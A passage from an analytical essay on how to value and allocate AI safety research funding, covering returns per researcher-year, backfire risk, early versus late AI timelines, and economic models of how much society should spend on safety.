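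f = hD / (1 − hP)

The table uses 15,000 researcher-years and a minimum difficulty of 100.

| | Difficulty up to 100,000 researcher-years | Difficulty up to 100 million researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| A solution removes all the risk | f = 37% | f = 8% |
| A solution removes half the risk | f = 8% | f = 3% |

The calculators' 5 to 10 percent is therefore a reasonable guess for someone with these beliefs, but so are values well outside that range. The highest entry comes from a case where the field is already likely to succeed, so little risk remains and a doubling removes a large part of it.

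Surveys of experts are another source of estimates. Researchers surveyed on existential risk typically expect an effective project to lower it by 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars, according to *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), a talk about the work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes.

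The shortcut gives a much higher figure than the survey. At $200,000 per researcher-year, a billion dollars buys 5,000 researcher-years, which raises total effort from 15,000 to 20,000. With p and f both at 10 percent, that lowers existential risk by 0.42 percentage points, or 42 basis points. To match the survey range with p still at 10 percent, f would have to be between about 0.02 and 2.4 percent. Some of the gap may arise because the survey answers cover other existential risks, or because respondents expect a large project to pay more for each year of useful work. Still, anyone who uses 10 percent for f should be able to explain why the surveyed researchers are too pessimistic.

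Forecasters disagree less about p. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and specialists put it at 3 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of about eight, while the ends of the survey range for what a billion dollars achieves differ by a factor of 100.

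Back-casting, which would estimate f from how much past doublings lowered the risk, is difficult because nobody observes the risk directly and forecasts of it are a poor substitute. A forecaster who expected the field to grow has already counted the benefits of that growth, so the forecast should fall only if the field grows more than expected or learns something encouraging. News about AI capabilities also changes the forecast, for unrelated reasons.

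Back-casting can at least rule out some values of f, the share of the remaining risk that each doubling of researcher-years removes. For a given final risk, assuming a higher f implies a higher starting risk. Going from 100 to 15,000 researcher-years takes 7.2 doublings. If each doubling removes 10 percent of the remaining risk and 10 percent risk is left at the end, the risk with only 100 researcher-years would have been 21 percent. If each doubling removed 30 percent, the starting risk would have been 132 percent, which is impossible. With these inputs, a constant f can't be above about 27 percent.

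### Solutions that developers don't use

In the table above, a safety method might remove only half the risk because it fails half the time, or because the companies building dangerous systems don't use it. More research may fix a faulty method, but it helps much less when a company finds a good method too slow or too expensive.

A user of Rethink Priorities' model asked why it gave a safety project costing over $8 billion only about a 3 percent chance of success. Staff replied that if the technical problems are very hard, no amount of money may be enough to solve them in time, and if they are easy, the extra money probably isn't needed. Even for problems in between, they said the political challenge of getting solutions adopted looked "extremely daunting". They added that a billionaire with no ties to the AI world might have more trouble getting expertise and cooperation than an insider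 or the US government would.

Adoption is harder still if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe. If five companies can build dangerous systems and each has an independent 90 percent chance of using a known safety method, the chance that all five use it is 59 percent. If the method prevents catastrophe only when everyone uses it, a model that treats the problem as solved once the method exists overstates the benefit of research by about 70 percent.

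The overstatement can be worse for extra research than for research already done. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Developers adopt the solution with 90 percent probability if the problem is easy, because the solution is cheap, and with 30 percent probability if it is hard, because the solution is expensive. Researchers would probably solve an easy problem anyway, so extra work mainly raises the chance of solving a hard one. A modeller who multiplied by the average adoption probability of 60 percent, rather than by 30 percent, would value the extra work at nearly twice its true worth.

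This pessimism may not apply to techniques that make a system more reliable for customers. Companies have their own reason to use these techniques, so the chance of adoption may be close to one. This commercial appeal is also the main reason some people think safety research does harm.

### Research that raises the risk

One reader of Hazem's post thought its largest omission was the possibility that safety research does more harm than good. The reader believed that much past safety research had accelerated AI development by making AI easier to commercialise. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a more capable successor. The reader would have preferred more theoretical work with no direct use in products.

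Whether safety work does net harm depends on the size of this effect. A field that grows by 21 percent a year does about 2,600 of its first 15,000 researcher-years of work in the final year, and would lose those 2,600 if dangerous systems arrived a year sooner. One researcher-year of safety work therefore does net harm if it brings dangerous systems closer by more than 1/2,600 of a year, or a little over three hours. This threshold doesn't depend on p or f, because the gain and the loss are both amounts of research.

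If every one of the 15,000 researcher-years brought dangerous AI three hours closer, the field as a whole would bring it more than five years closer. Three hours seems too much for the average researcher-year, since AI companies have their own strong reasons to make their products obey users, and much of that work would have happened anyway. An effect of that size is more plausible for a few widely used techniques. A technique that took 100 researcher-years to develop would roughly cancel its own benefit if it brought dangerous systems two weeks closer. This calculation includes only lost research time, so the harm would be greater if the earlier arrival also left governments less prepared.

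Safety work might also raise the risk without improving any product. Readers of Taylor's table suggested several ways:

- Researchers have an incentive to speak well of their field and their employers, which could give decision-makers a false sense of safety.
- Fixing small failures might remove the warnings that would have led to stronger safeguards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar point about small catastrophes.
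- Talking about the danger can attract people to the technology. Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to bring about the companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

The last of these applies at least as much to strategy research and public advocacy as to technical work, so a funder can't avoid the problem by moving money from one to the other. After reading these comments, Taylor revised a passage that had called strong negative consequences unlikely. Taylor now accepts that they are possible, but argues that they would have to be very large to outweigh a serious chance of preventing extinction. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the harm in question is also a higher chance of extinction, so the size of the stakes can't settle whether the research helps.

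### Modelling an uncertain sign

The simplest way to include harm is to average over the two possibilities. Hazem suggested a 90 percent chance that a doubling lowers the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent. The expected f is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 percent. It falls to 2 percent if the chance of being helpful is 60 percent, and to zero if the chance is 50 percent. The reader who had raised the problem wasn't satisfied, and thought people entering the field should first be able to explain why past safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it.

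A funder should also ask whether different projects would go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a funder makes 100 equally large grants, each with a 55 percent chance of helping and a 45 percent chance of doing an equal amount of harm. If the outcomes are independent, the grants together have about an 82 percent chance of doing more good than harm. If they all depend on one question, such as whether better safety methods speed up AI, the chance stays at 55 percent however many grants the funder makes. The expected value is the same in both cases.

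Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model allows for the possibility that work meant to reduce existential risk increases it. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by simulating each one many times. In each simulation, an existential risk project may lower the risk, raise it or have no effect. The model then randomly determines whether a catastrophe happens. A project that lowers the risk gets credit only in the rare simulations where it prevents a catastrophe.

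The published overview states that AI projects have a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk by default, but gives no figures. Users have reported that the tool's settings for the large AI project were a 97.3 percent chance of no effect, a 70 percent chance that any effect would be good, and a harmful effect 30 percent as large as a beneficial one. The chance of success is therefore 2.7 percent times 70 percent, or 1.9 percent. The "3 percent" that the other user questioned was the chance of any effect, good or bad.

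These figures shouldn't carry much weight. Rethink Priorities had planned to provide defaults based on the best evidence and expert opinion, but its staff couldn't agree on them. The team now tells users to put "very little trust" in the project defaults. One user noticed that the large AI project was more likely than the small one to achieve nothing, and a team member agreed this was odd.

The structure is more useful than the defaults. Let e be the chance of any effect, g the chance that an effect is good, and m the size of the harm compared with the benefit. The expected result, as a share of the full benefit, is:

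e [g − (1 − g) m]

The table compares the reported settings with a scenario that Clatterbuck describes from her colleague Laura Duffy's work. In that scenario, a project has a 20 percent chance of having any effect, and any effect it has is 55 percent likely to be good.

| | No harm (m = 0) | Harm half as large (m = 0.5) | Harm equally large (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of any effect, 55% good | 11% | 6.5% | 2% |
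| 2.7% chance of any effect, 70% good | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The project in the upper row is worth almost six times as much as the one below it if the harm is negligible, but less than twice as much if harm and benefit are equally large. The probability of having any effect can't change the sign of the result, so a funder who is worried about harm learns more from studying g and m.

Clatterbuck argues that backfire matters most for projects with small effects. In the formula, backfire lowers the value of large and small projects by the same proportion, but her point makes sense when a funder has another use for the money. Duffy found that, counting only benefits over the next few generations, existential risk projects that avert less than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars are roughly comparable to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. If allowing for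 backfire halves a project's value, one that seemed to avert 10 basis points per billion dollars still does much better than bed nets, but one that seemed to avert 2 falls below the threshold.

Simulations can also get the sign of a project's effect wrong when the probabilities are very small. Suppose a project has a 7 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 3 in a million chance of causing one. The model's standard run of 150,000 simulations would contain on average about one prevented catastrophe and half of one caused. About half of such runs would show a net benefit, a third no net effect, and a sixth net harm. A run of a billion simulations would contain about 7,000 prevented catastrophes and 3,000 caused, which is enough to make the sign clear. Rethink Priorities reports the same problem in the real model. When the model counts the long-term future, its estimates switch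 between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilize only after billions of simulations.

More simulations remove this noise, but they can't correct a wrong assumption. The model draws each input independently, although some are probably related. Rethink Priorities gives the example of backfire and space settlement. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would otherwise spread quickly through space, the harms would fall mostly on the largest futures. The expected value of the work could then become hugely negative even if most projects helped.

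Some funders also give more weight to avoiding harm than to doing an equal amount of good. With the 20 percent and 55 percent figures and harm half as large as the benefit, the expected result is 6.5 percent of the full benefit. It drops to 2 percent if the funder counts harm double and to −2.5 percent if the funder counts it triple, so two funders who agree on every probability can disagree about whether a safety project is worth funding. In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a donation fund based on a newer model, which scores charitable funds under eight attitudes to risk. One uses plain expected value, while others give significant extra weight to avoiding harm.

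## Allocating work when the deadline is uncertain

Dangerous AI systems might arrive in three years or in fifty, and different research would help in each case. The calculations of risk reduction assumed a known amount of research before those systems arrive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) built two small models to compare work that prepares for an early arrival with work that prepares for a late one.

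### Early AI and late AI

Cotton-Barratt called the safety problem S (for "soon") if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L (for "later") if it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He left out later arrivals because today's work probably matters less for them. He put the cut-off at 20 years because his impression was that the best strategy shifts there from direct work on safety to building up the field, which could take decades to produce results.

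His direct-value model assumes that extra work today doesn't change how much work anyone else does. The value v of one more unit of work on a problem is then the probability p of facing that problem, times the chance that the extra unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r. Here r is all the effort the problem will receive before its deadline, and n is the relevance of work done today. Relevance is lower for distant problems because of nearsightedness. The ratio of the two values is:

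v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

Suppose S would receive 1,000 researcher-years before its deadline and L would receive 10,000, and the difficulty of each is log-uniform over three orders of magnitude. One more researcher-year adds 145 in a million to the chance of solving S and 14.5 in a million to the chance of solving L. If S is 0.22 times as likely as L, this tenfold advantage shrinks to a factor of 2.2. If today's work is also 1.5 times as relevant to S, work on S is worth 3.3 times as much as work on L.

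The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work later. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so raising it by 1 percent now means that it is still 1 percent higher at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 percent adds the same chance of success whatever the total is. The date therefore drops out, and only past work, h, matters:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

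If people have so far put 100 researcher-years into S and 300 into L, one more researcher-year raises the total by 1 percent for S and 0.33 percent for L. Multiplying S's threefold advantage by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on L is now worth about 1.5 times as much as work on S.

The models give different results because a late deadline leaves more time for other people's work. That later work makes today's contribution less important in the direct-value model, but in the growth model today's contribution causes some of it. With the invented totals, one researcher-year of growth work adds 10 researcher-years to S by its deadline (1 percent of 1,000) and 33 to L (0.33 percent of 10,000). Cotton-Barratt concluded that people working on L should aim mainly to attract attention and further work. He chose assumptions that err in different directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

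### A handful of estimates

The values 0.22, 1.5, 10 and 3 in these examples are the medians of estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
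| Past work, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI arrives within 70 years, it has an 18 percent chance of arriving in the first 20. At the highest estimate, 1.7, that chance is 63 percent. The eight researchers gave their probabilities after a discussion, so they may have influenced one another.

The medians could easily change because there are few estimates and they vary widely. If the probability ratio stays at 0.22, work on S comes out ahead in 19 of the 25 possible pairings of the five relevance estimates with the five effort estimates. In the growth model, it comes out ahead with only two of the five estimates of past work. Combining the most extreme answers gives direct-value ratios from 0.12 to 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He still saw a weak case for more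 work on S and a stronger one for studying the parameters.

The effort ratio r is also easy to get wrong. The value of extra work depends on 1/r, so a modeller should average 1/r across the possibilities, not r. Suppose S will receive 100 units of effort, and L is equally likely to receive 200 or 2,000. The average for L is 1,100, which gives a ratio of 11. Averaging 1/r is equivalent to using a ratio of only about 3.6, because extra work on L would be much more valuable if L received only 200 units.

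### Ord's case for growth first

A year earlier, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) had used the word "nearsightedness" for a different question, when to do a piece of work. If a threat is decades away, research done now may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach. Mainstream researchers might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

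Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord listed course-setting (checking whether the effort is going in the right direction and correcting it if not), self-improvement such as training, and growth in the money or labour available later. He suggested that an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended more course-setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more direct research on specific risks after that. Much course-setting is strategy research, so his argument also supports doing strategy research early.

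Ord allowed for exceptions. Some research may need to start early because its many stages have to be done in order, though he was less certain of this effect than of the others. Early direct research can also show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and help with fundraising. He counted these benefits as reasons to do direct research for the sake of growth and better direction.

Ord's schedule depended on AI being far away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of experts, found a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Ord took the survey to mean that most of the risk from AI was at least 25 years away. Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model covers the possibility that this was wrong. Researchers can put off work on L until they understand the problem better, but if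 AI comes early, nobody will have another chance to work on S.

The two also differ on the size of the nearsightedness effect. If work on L keeps a tenth of its value when done now, a relevance ratio of 1.5 implies that work on S keeps 15 percent, which seems low for a problem that may be less than 20 years away. If work on S kept half its value, the relevance ratio would be 5, and the direct-value ratio would rise from 3.3 to 11.

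### The same model with 2026 forecasts

Forecasters now expect AI much sooner than they used to, but they still disagree widely about when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the chance that they agree by 2039 is 25 percent, rising to 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

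Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. He also describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for expecting AI early. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives a 24 percent chance that it arrives after the next two presidential terms and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years.

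The table is an illustration, not an estimate. It uses a 20-year window shifted to 2026–2046, values interpolated between each forecast's published points, and the unchanged 2015 medians of 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total effort.

| Forecast | Chance that AI comes in the first 20 years, if it comes within about 70 | p(S)/p(L) | v(S)/v(L), direct-value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's respondents, 2015 | 18% | 0.22 | 3.3 |
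| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 41% | 0.7 | 10 |
| Ord | 72% | 2.6 | 39 |
| Kokotajlo | 86% | 6 | 90 |

Even the late forecast triples the 2015 result. But the rows describe different events, and a modeller should be careful about borrowing dates for easier milestones. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, one author gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. An automated coder would probably come before AGI, and the figures assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

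The 20-year window has also become too wide to separate different kinds of work. A doctorate started today could help if AI arrives in 2040 but not if it arrives in 2028. With a cut-off at five years, Ord's one in five chance of an early arrival gives a probability ratio of 0.25 and a direct-value ratio of about 4. The direct-value ratio is about 16 under Kokotajlo's forecast, and roughly 1.7 under the expert panel's if its chance for the first five years is about 10 percent.

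The effort ratio of 10 also needs revising, because AI systems may do much of the safety research shortly before either deadline. If human researchers would supply 10,000 researcher-years before an early deadline and 100,000 before a late one, and AI systems would add the equivalent of 100,000 in both cases, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.8. With the 20-year cut-off, the panel's result falls from 10 to 1.9.

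Work on S is also worth more in the growth model, by a factor of 2.1, given the panel's probability ratio of 0.7 and the 2015 figure for past work. But the field has since done a lot of research on current systems. If past work on L is now only half as large as past work on S, the factor falls to 0.35, which makes work on L worth almost three times as much. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline, which would provide the updated figure for past work that the model needs.

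A funder who updated the model often would also face shifting forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their median forecasts for AI that matches top experts about 1.5 years earlier after a single quarter. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) describes people moving their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in early 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that survey answers differ substantially depending on how the question is worded. Moving money after every update could mean closing research groups before they had finished hiring.

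### How much more an early scenario matters

Cotton-Barratt's simplified models treat the stakes as equal in S and L. One reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that early scenarios are riskier and that riskier worlds usually offer more opportunity to make a difference. If an unsolved safety problem led to catastrophe 30 percent of the time in S and 10 percent of the time in L, both models' ratios would triple.

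The same reply argues that work on early scenarios transfers well to late ones, while work on late scenarios transfers less well to early ones in practice. This can make work on S the better choice even when the models favour L. In the 2015 growth model, work on L is worth 1 and work on S is worth 0.66. If work on S were also half as effective for L as work aimed at L, it would be worth 0.66 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.16. If work on L were only a tenth as effective for S as work aimed at S, it would be worth 1 + 0.1 × 0.66 = 1.07.

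Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives reasons to doubt that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. If AI comes later, people have longer to build resources and improve their understanding before the critical period. The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one, which may differ depending on whether AI comes early or late.

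In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord called work for early scenarios more concrete and more neglected, but he still thinks the field underrates projects that need five years or more. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect has a 20 percent chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80 percent of its expected value. A larger obstacle is that, in the direct-value model, a slow project would have to accomplish about four times as much per unit of effort to match early work. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

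In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided early scenarios for fear of looking foolish if AI didn't arrive. Ord now thinks that governments, academics and civil society should hedge more against early AI, but that AI safety specialists may be hedging too much. One of his readers disagreed about the specialists, arguing that they do too much alignment research and too little to delay dangerous AI.

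### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warns at the end of his paper that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions. In a more general version of the direct-value model, the value of another unit of work is proportional to r^(−η). The effort ratio then enters the model as [r(L)/r(S)]^η, where η is 1 for logarithmic returns, 0.5 for square-root returns and 0 for linear returns. The table keeps the relevance ratio at 1.5, the effort ratio at 10 and the cut-off at 20 years.

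| Returns | 2015 respondents | Expert panel, 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.33 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Square root | 1.0 | 3.3 | 28 |
| Power of 0.30 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 45 |
| Logarithmic | 3.3 | 10 | 90 |

The 2015 case for more direct work on S disappears if returns follow a square root and reverses if they are linear. With the 2026 probabilities, S is level or ahead in every row because the case no longer depends only on diminishing returns.

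An S-curve can strongly favour work on either the early scenario, S, or the late one, L. In the earlier example, the best guess was 10,000 researcher-years. If S would receive 300 researcher-years and L 3,000, the early effort is almost certain to fall short, and with the 2015 medians direct work on L is worth about 27 times as much as direct work on S. If S would receive 10,000 and L 100,000, the late problem is almost certain to be solved anyway, and work on S is worth about 30 times as much as work on L. Someone who thinks safety is hard, and is fairly sure how hard, should therefore be wary of the usual argument for working on early scenarios.

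Cotton-Barratt's advice to use work on L mainly for growth holds up better. One unit of direct work supplies n useful units by the deadline, while one unit of growth work supplies r/h. Growth work is therefore better by a factor of r/(hn), which doesn't depend on how returns diminish. With the 2015 medians, this factor is five times as large for L as for S. The advice depends on growth continuing, but Ord expects a movement to level off once it has reached the people who are easiest to recruit. After that, an early recruit adds one person's work instead of a lasting percentage increase in the movement's total work.

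## How much a whole society should spend on safety

A funder dividing a budget between early and late scenarios takes its size as given, but some economists ask how large it should be. They imagine a planner who can give up some of a society's consumption or computing power to lower the risk of catastrophe. The planner needs to know how much avoiding the risk is worth and how much each dollar would reduce it. Economists have a lot of evidence on the first but almost none on the second.

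### What avoiding the risk is worth

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 6 percent of GDP a year.

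The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without any special concern for the distant future. Jones also draws a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

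Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also include the benefits of AI. In their model, AI that can do all human work lets the economy grow about as fast as computing power, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. They ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept for that growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. The planner would pay a lot even when the risk is low, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk can't be eliminated.

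They find that this preference reverses only if the benefit of extra consumption has no upper limit. For example, suppose a year of life today is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, which is roughly Jones's $10 million spread over 40 years. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If a year's welfare is 5.5 − 1/c, even infinite consumption raises it only from 4.5 to 5.5, so the planner would accept at most an 18 percent chance of extinction in exchange. If welfare is 4.5 + ln c, a thousandfold rise in consumption raises it to 11.4, and the planner would accept a 61 percent chance.

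Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety. A planner's willingness to pay can't establish that by itself, because it doesn't show what the money would achieve.

### What the money would remove

Jones has an explicit function for this. Let R₀ be the risk with no spending, m the share of it that spending could ever remove, and q the fraction of that removable part that a full year of GDP would eliminate. After society has spent k years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is:

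R(k) = R₀ [(1 − m) + m(1 − q)^k]

In the baseline, R₀ is 1 percent, m and q are both one half, and society has ten years before the danger comes. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5 percent. The planner raises spending until the loss from giving up a little more consumption equals the gain from a little less risk.

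Jones takes the value of life from government practice and calls the 1 percent risk a reasonable benchmark given the uncertainty. He has no data on m or q, so he sets each to one half and then tries a wide range of values.

The middle column of the table gives his results. The right-hand column recalculates them with one change, explained below.

| | Best share of GDP each year, as Jones reports it | Best share if the model counts every year's cost |
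|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0 |
| Twenty years until the danger, not ten | 10.2% | 0 |
| Some value on future generations | 29.5% | about 5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from broad ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

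These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. The baseline planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. But Jones values removing all the removable risk at only about 0.6 of a year's GDP, less than half the cost. (After ten years of ageing and discounting, a life is worth roughly 120 years of consumption, and half of 1 percent of that is 0.6.) The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

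When the model includes the cost in all ten years, the first dollar of baseline spending returns only about 42 cents, so the best share of GDP to spend is zero. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lowest median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best share is about 8 percent. His conclusion that society should spend at least 1 percent may still be right, but only if the risk is higher than his baseline or spending is more effective.

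The baseline is very pessimistic by the standards of people who work on these risks, so spending could well be more effective than it assumes. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so his value of q implies that the first billion dollars lowers the risk by about 0.001 basis points. The researchers in the survey Clatterbuck described expected an effective project to lower the risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, at least 80 times as much.

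We can put those answers into Jones's curve, using his 1 percent risk and counting the cost in every year. The best US budget over the ten years is then about $180 billion a year if safety work is as effective as the low end of the answers, and about $4 billion a year if it is as effective as the high end. The budget is smaller when the work is more effective because less spending is enough to remove most of the risk that spending can remove. Both figures are above the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026.

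### Willingness to pay is not effectiveness

In the case with a 5 percent risk, half of it removable, removing that half is worth about three years of GDP, regardless of how effective safety research is. Only q varies in the table. It is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP on safety research would eliminate. The return on the first dollar is the value of removing the removable risk, in years of GDP, multiplied by −ln(1 − q). The planner spends nothing unless that return is more than a dollar.

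| Removable risk eliminated by a year of GDP | Return on the first dollar | Best share of GDP each year for ten years | Removable risk eliminated at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | $0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | $1.09 | 1.5% | 5% |
| 40% | $1.56 | 6% | 27% |
| 50% | $2.12 | 8% | 44% |
| 80% | $4.91 | 9% | 76% |
| 99% | $14.06 | 5.5% | 92% |

If the assumed effectiveness of safety spending rises from 25 to 40 percent, the best share of GDP to spend rises from zero to 6 percent, or about $1.7 trillion a year in the United States. Nobody knows enough about safety research to say which value is closer to the truth. The planner's willingness to pay is the same in every row, so it isn't evidence of how well the research works.

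Willingness to pay sets a ceiling on spending. A society that values removing a risk at three years of GDP should never spend more than that on it. A high willingness to pay may justify funding even work with a modest chance of success, and it is a reason to find out whether such work exists.

Jones keeps willingness to pay separate from effectiveness, then multiplies the two. He finds that the best budget is zero when the risk is low and the technology for reducing it is poor. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said he couldn't give the exact right number. Growiec and Prettner go further and infer underinvestment from what the planner in their model would pay. They may well be right, but their inference depends on the assumption that more money would buy more safety.

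Jones's average of 8.1 percent is also a problem to read as advice, because each simulation finds the best budget for a planner who already knows how effective spending is. A real government has to choose before it knows. Suppose, in the 5 percent case, that spending is equally likely to be useless or to have a q of one half. The best budgets are then zero and 8.3 percent of GDP, which average about 4 percent. But a government that must commit to one share without knowing which is true should spend only 0.6 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the money will achieve nothing.

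These budgets are also far larger than any that researchers have observed. One percent of US GDP would pay for about 1.45 million researchers at $200,000 each, while McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025. A good part of such a budget would have to go to computing power rather than salaries, and much of the rest to training people who don't yet work on safety. No evidence supports the shape of a smooth curve that runs from the present field to one a thousand times larger.

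### Safety as a stock of technology

Jones's planner buys lower risk directly. In reality, much of the money pays for research whose results last. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models this with two sectors, one producing consumption and the other producing safety. Each employs scientists, who add to its stock of technology, and workers, who use that technology to make goods. The safety stock grows by the idea production function, with safety scientists as the labour. Workers then turn the technology into safety goods, H, and the annual hazard of an existential catastrophe is:

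hazard = δ C^ε H^(−β)

C is total consumption, δ is a constant, ε is how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β is how strongly safety goods lower it. For illustration, Aschenbrenner sets ε to 0.4 and β to 0.3. With these values, doubling safety goods alone cuts the hazard by 19 percent, while doubling both consumption and safety goods raises it by 7 percent. If consumption doubles, society needs 2.5 times as many safety goods to keep the hazard unchanged.

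If ε is larger than β, a society that always gives the same share of its people to safety faces an ever-growing hazard. Aschenbrenner's planner instead moves workers, and later scientists, into safety as people get richer, because another unit of consumption then matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. In his simulation, the hazard rises for a while and then falls towards zero. He calls the dangerous middle period a "time of perils". The planner shifts people into safety even though it is impatient and doesn't count the growing number of future people.

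This happy outcome requires research to keep up. Humanity can't avoid an eventual catastrophe if:

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

Here λ and φ are the exponents of the idea production function, and α measures how much new technology raises a worker's output. The right-hand side describes how well a growing population turns into better technology, and Aschenbrenner uses estimates for the whole economy to put it between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, with ε at 0.4, humanity has a chance of lasting survival if β is 0.3 but none if β is 0.25. As with Jones, a small change in the assumed effectiveness of safety work changes the answer. AI systems that did research would weaken this condition, because the supply of scientists would no longer depend on population growth.

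Aschenbrenner has no estimate of β, but he infers that ε is probably larger because man-made dangers grew over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen. He found no good data on that spending, and he warns that his simulation isn't a formal calibration. The inference also depends on treating total consumption, C, as the source of danger. A country that built twice as many houses and restaurants would raise C without making AI more dangerous, and the new risks of the past century may have come more from a few particular inventions.

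Safety goods in this model include everything from locks on nuclear weapons to arms treaties, so it can't be used to compare technical research with strategy research. Its main contribution is to the question of how fast technology should develop. The later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), argues that once a risky technology exists, stopping progress is also risky. Faster development can bring solutions sooner and make society rich enough to pay for them, so the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

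### Dividing a frontier laboratory's compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea of a safety stock to a single AI laboratory. The laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and total compute doubles every six months.

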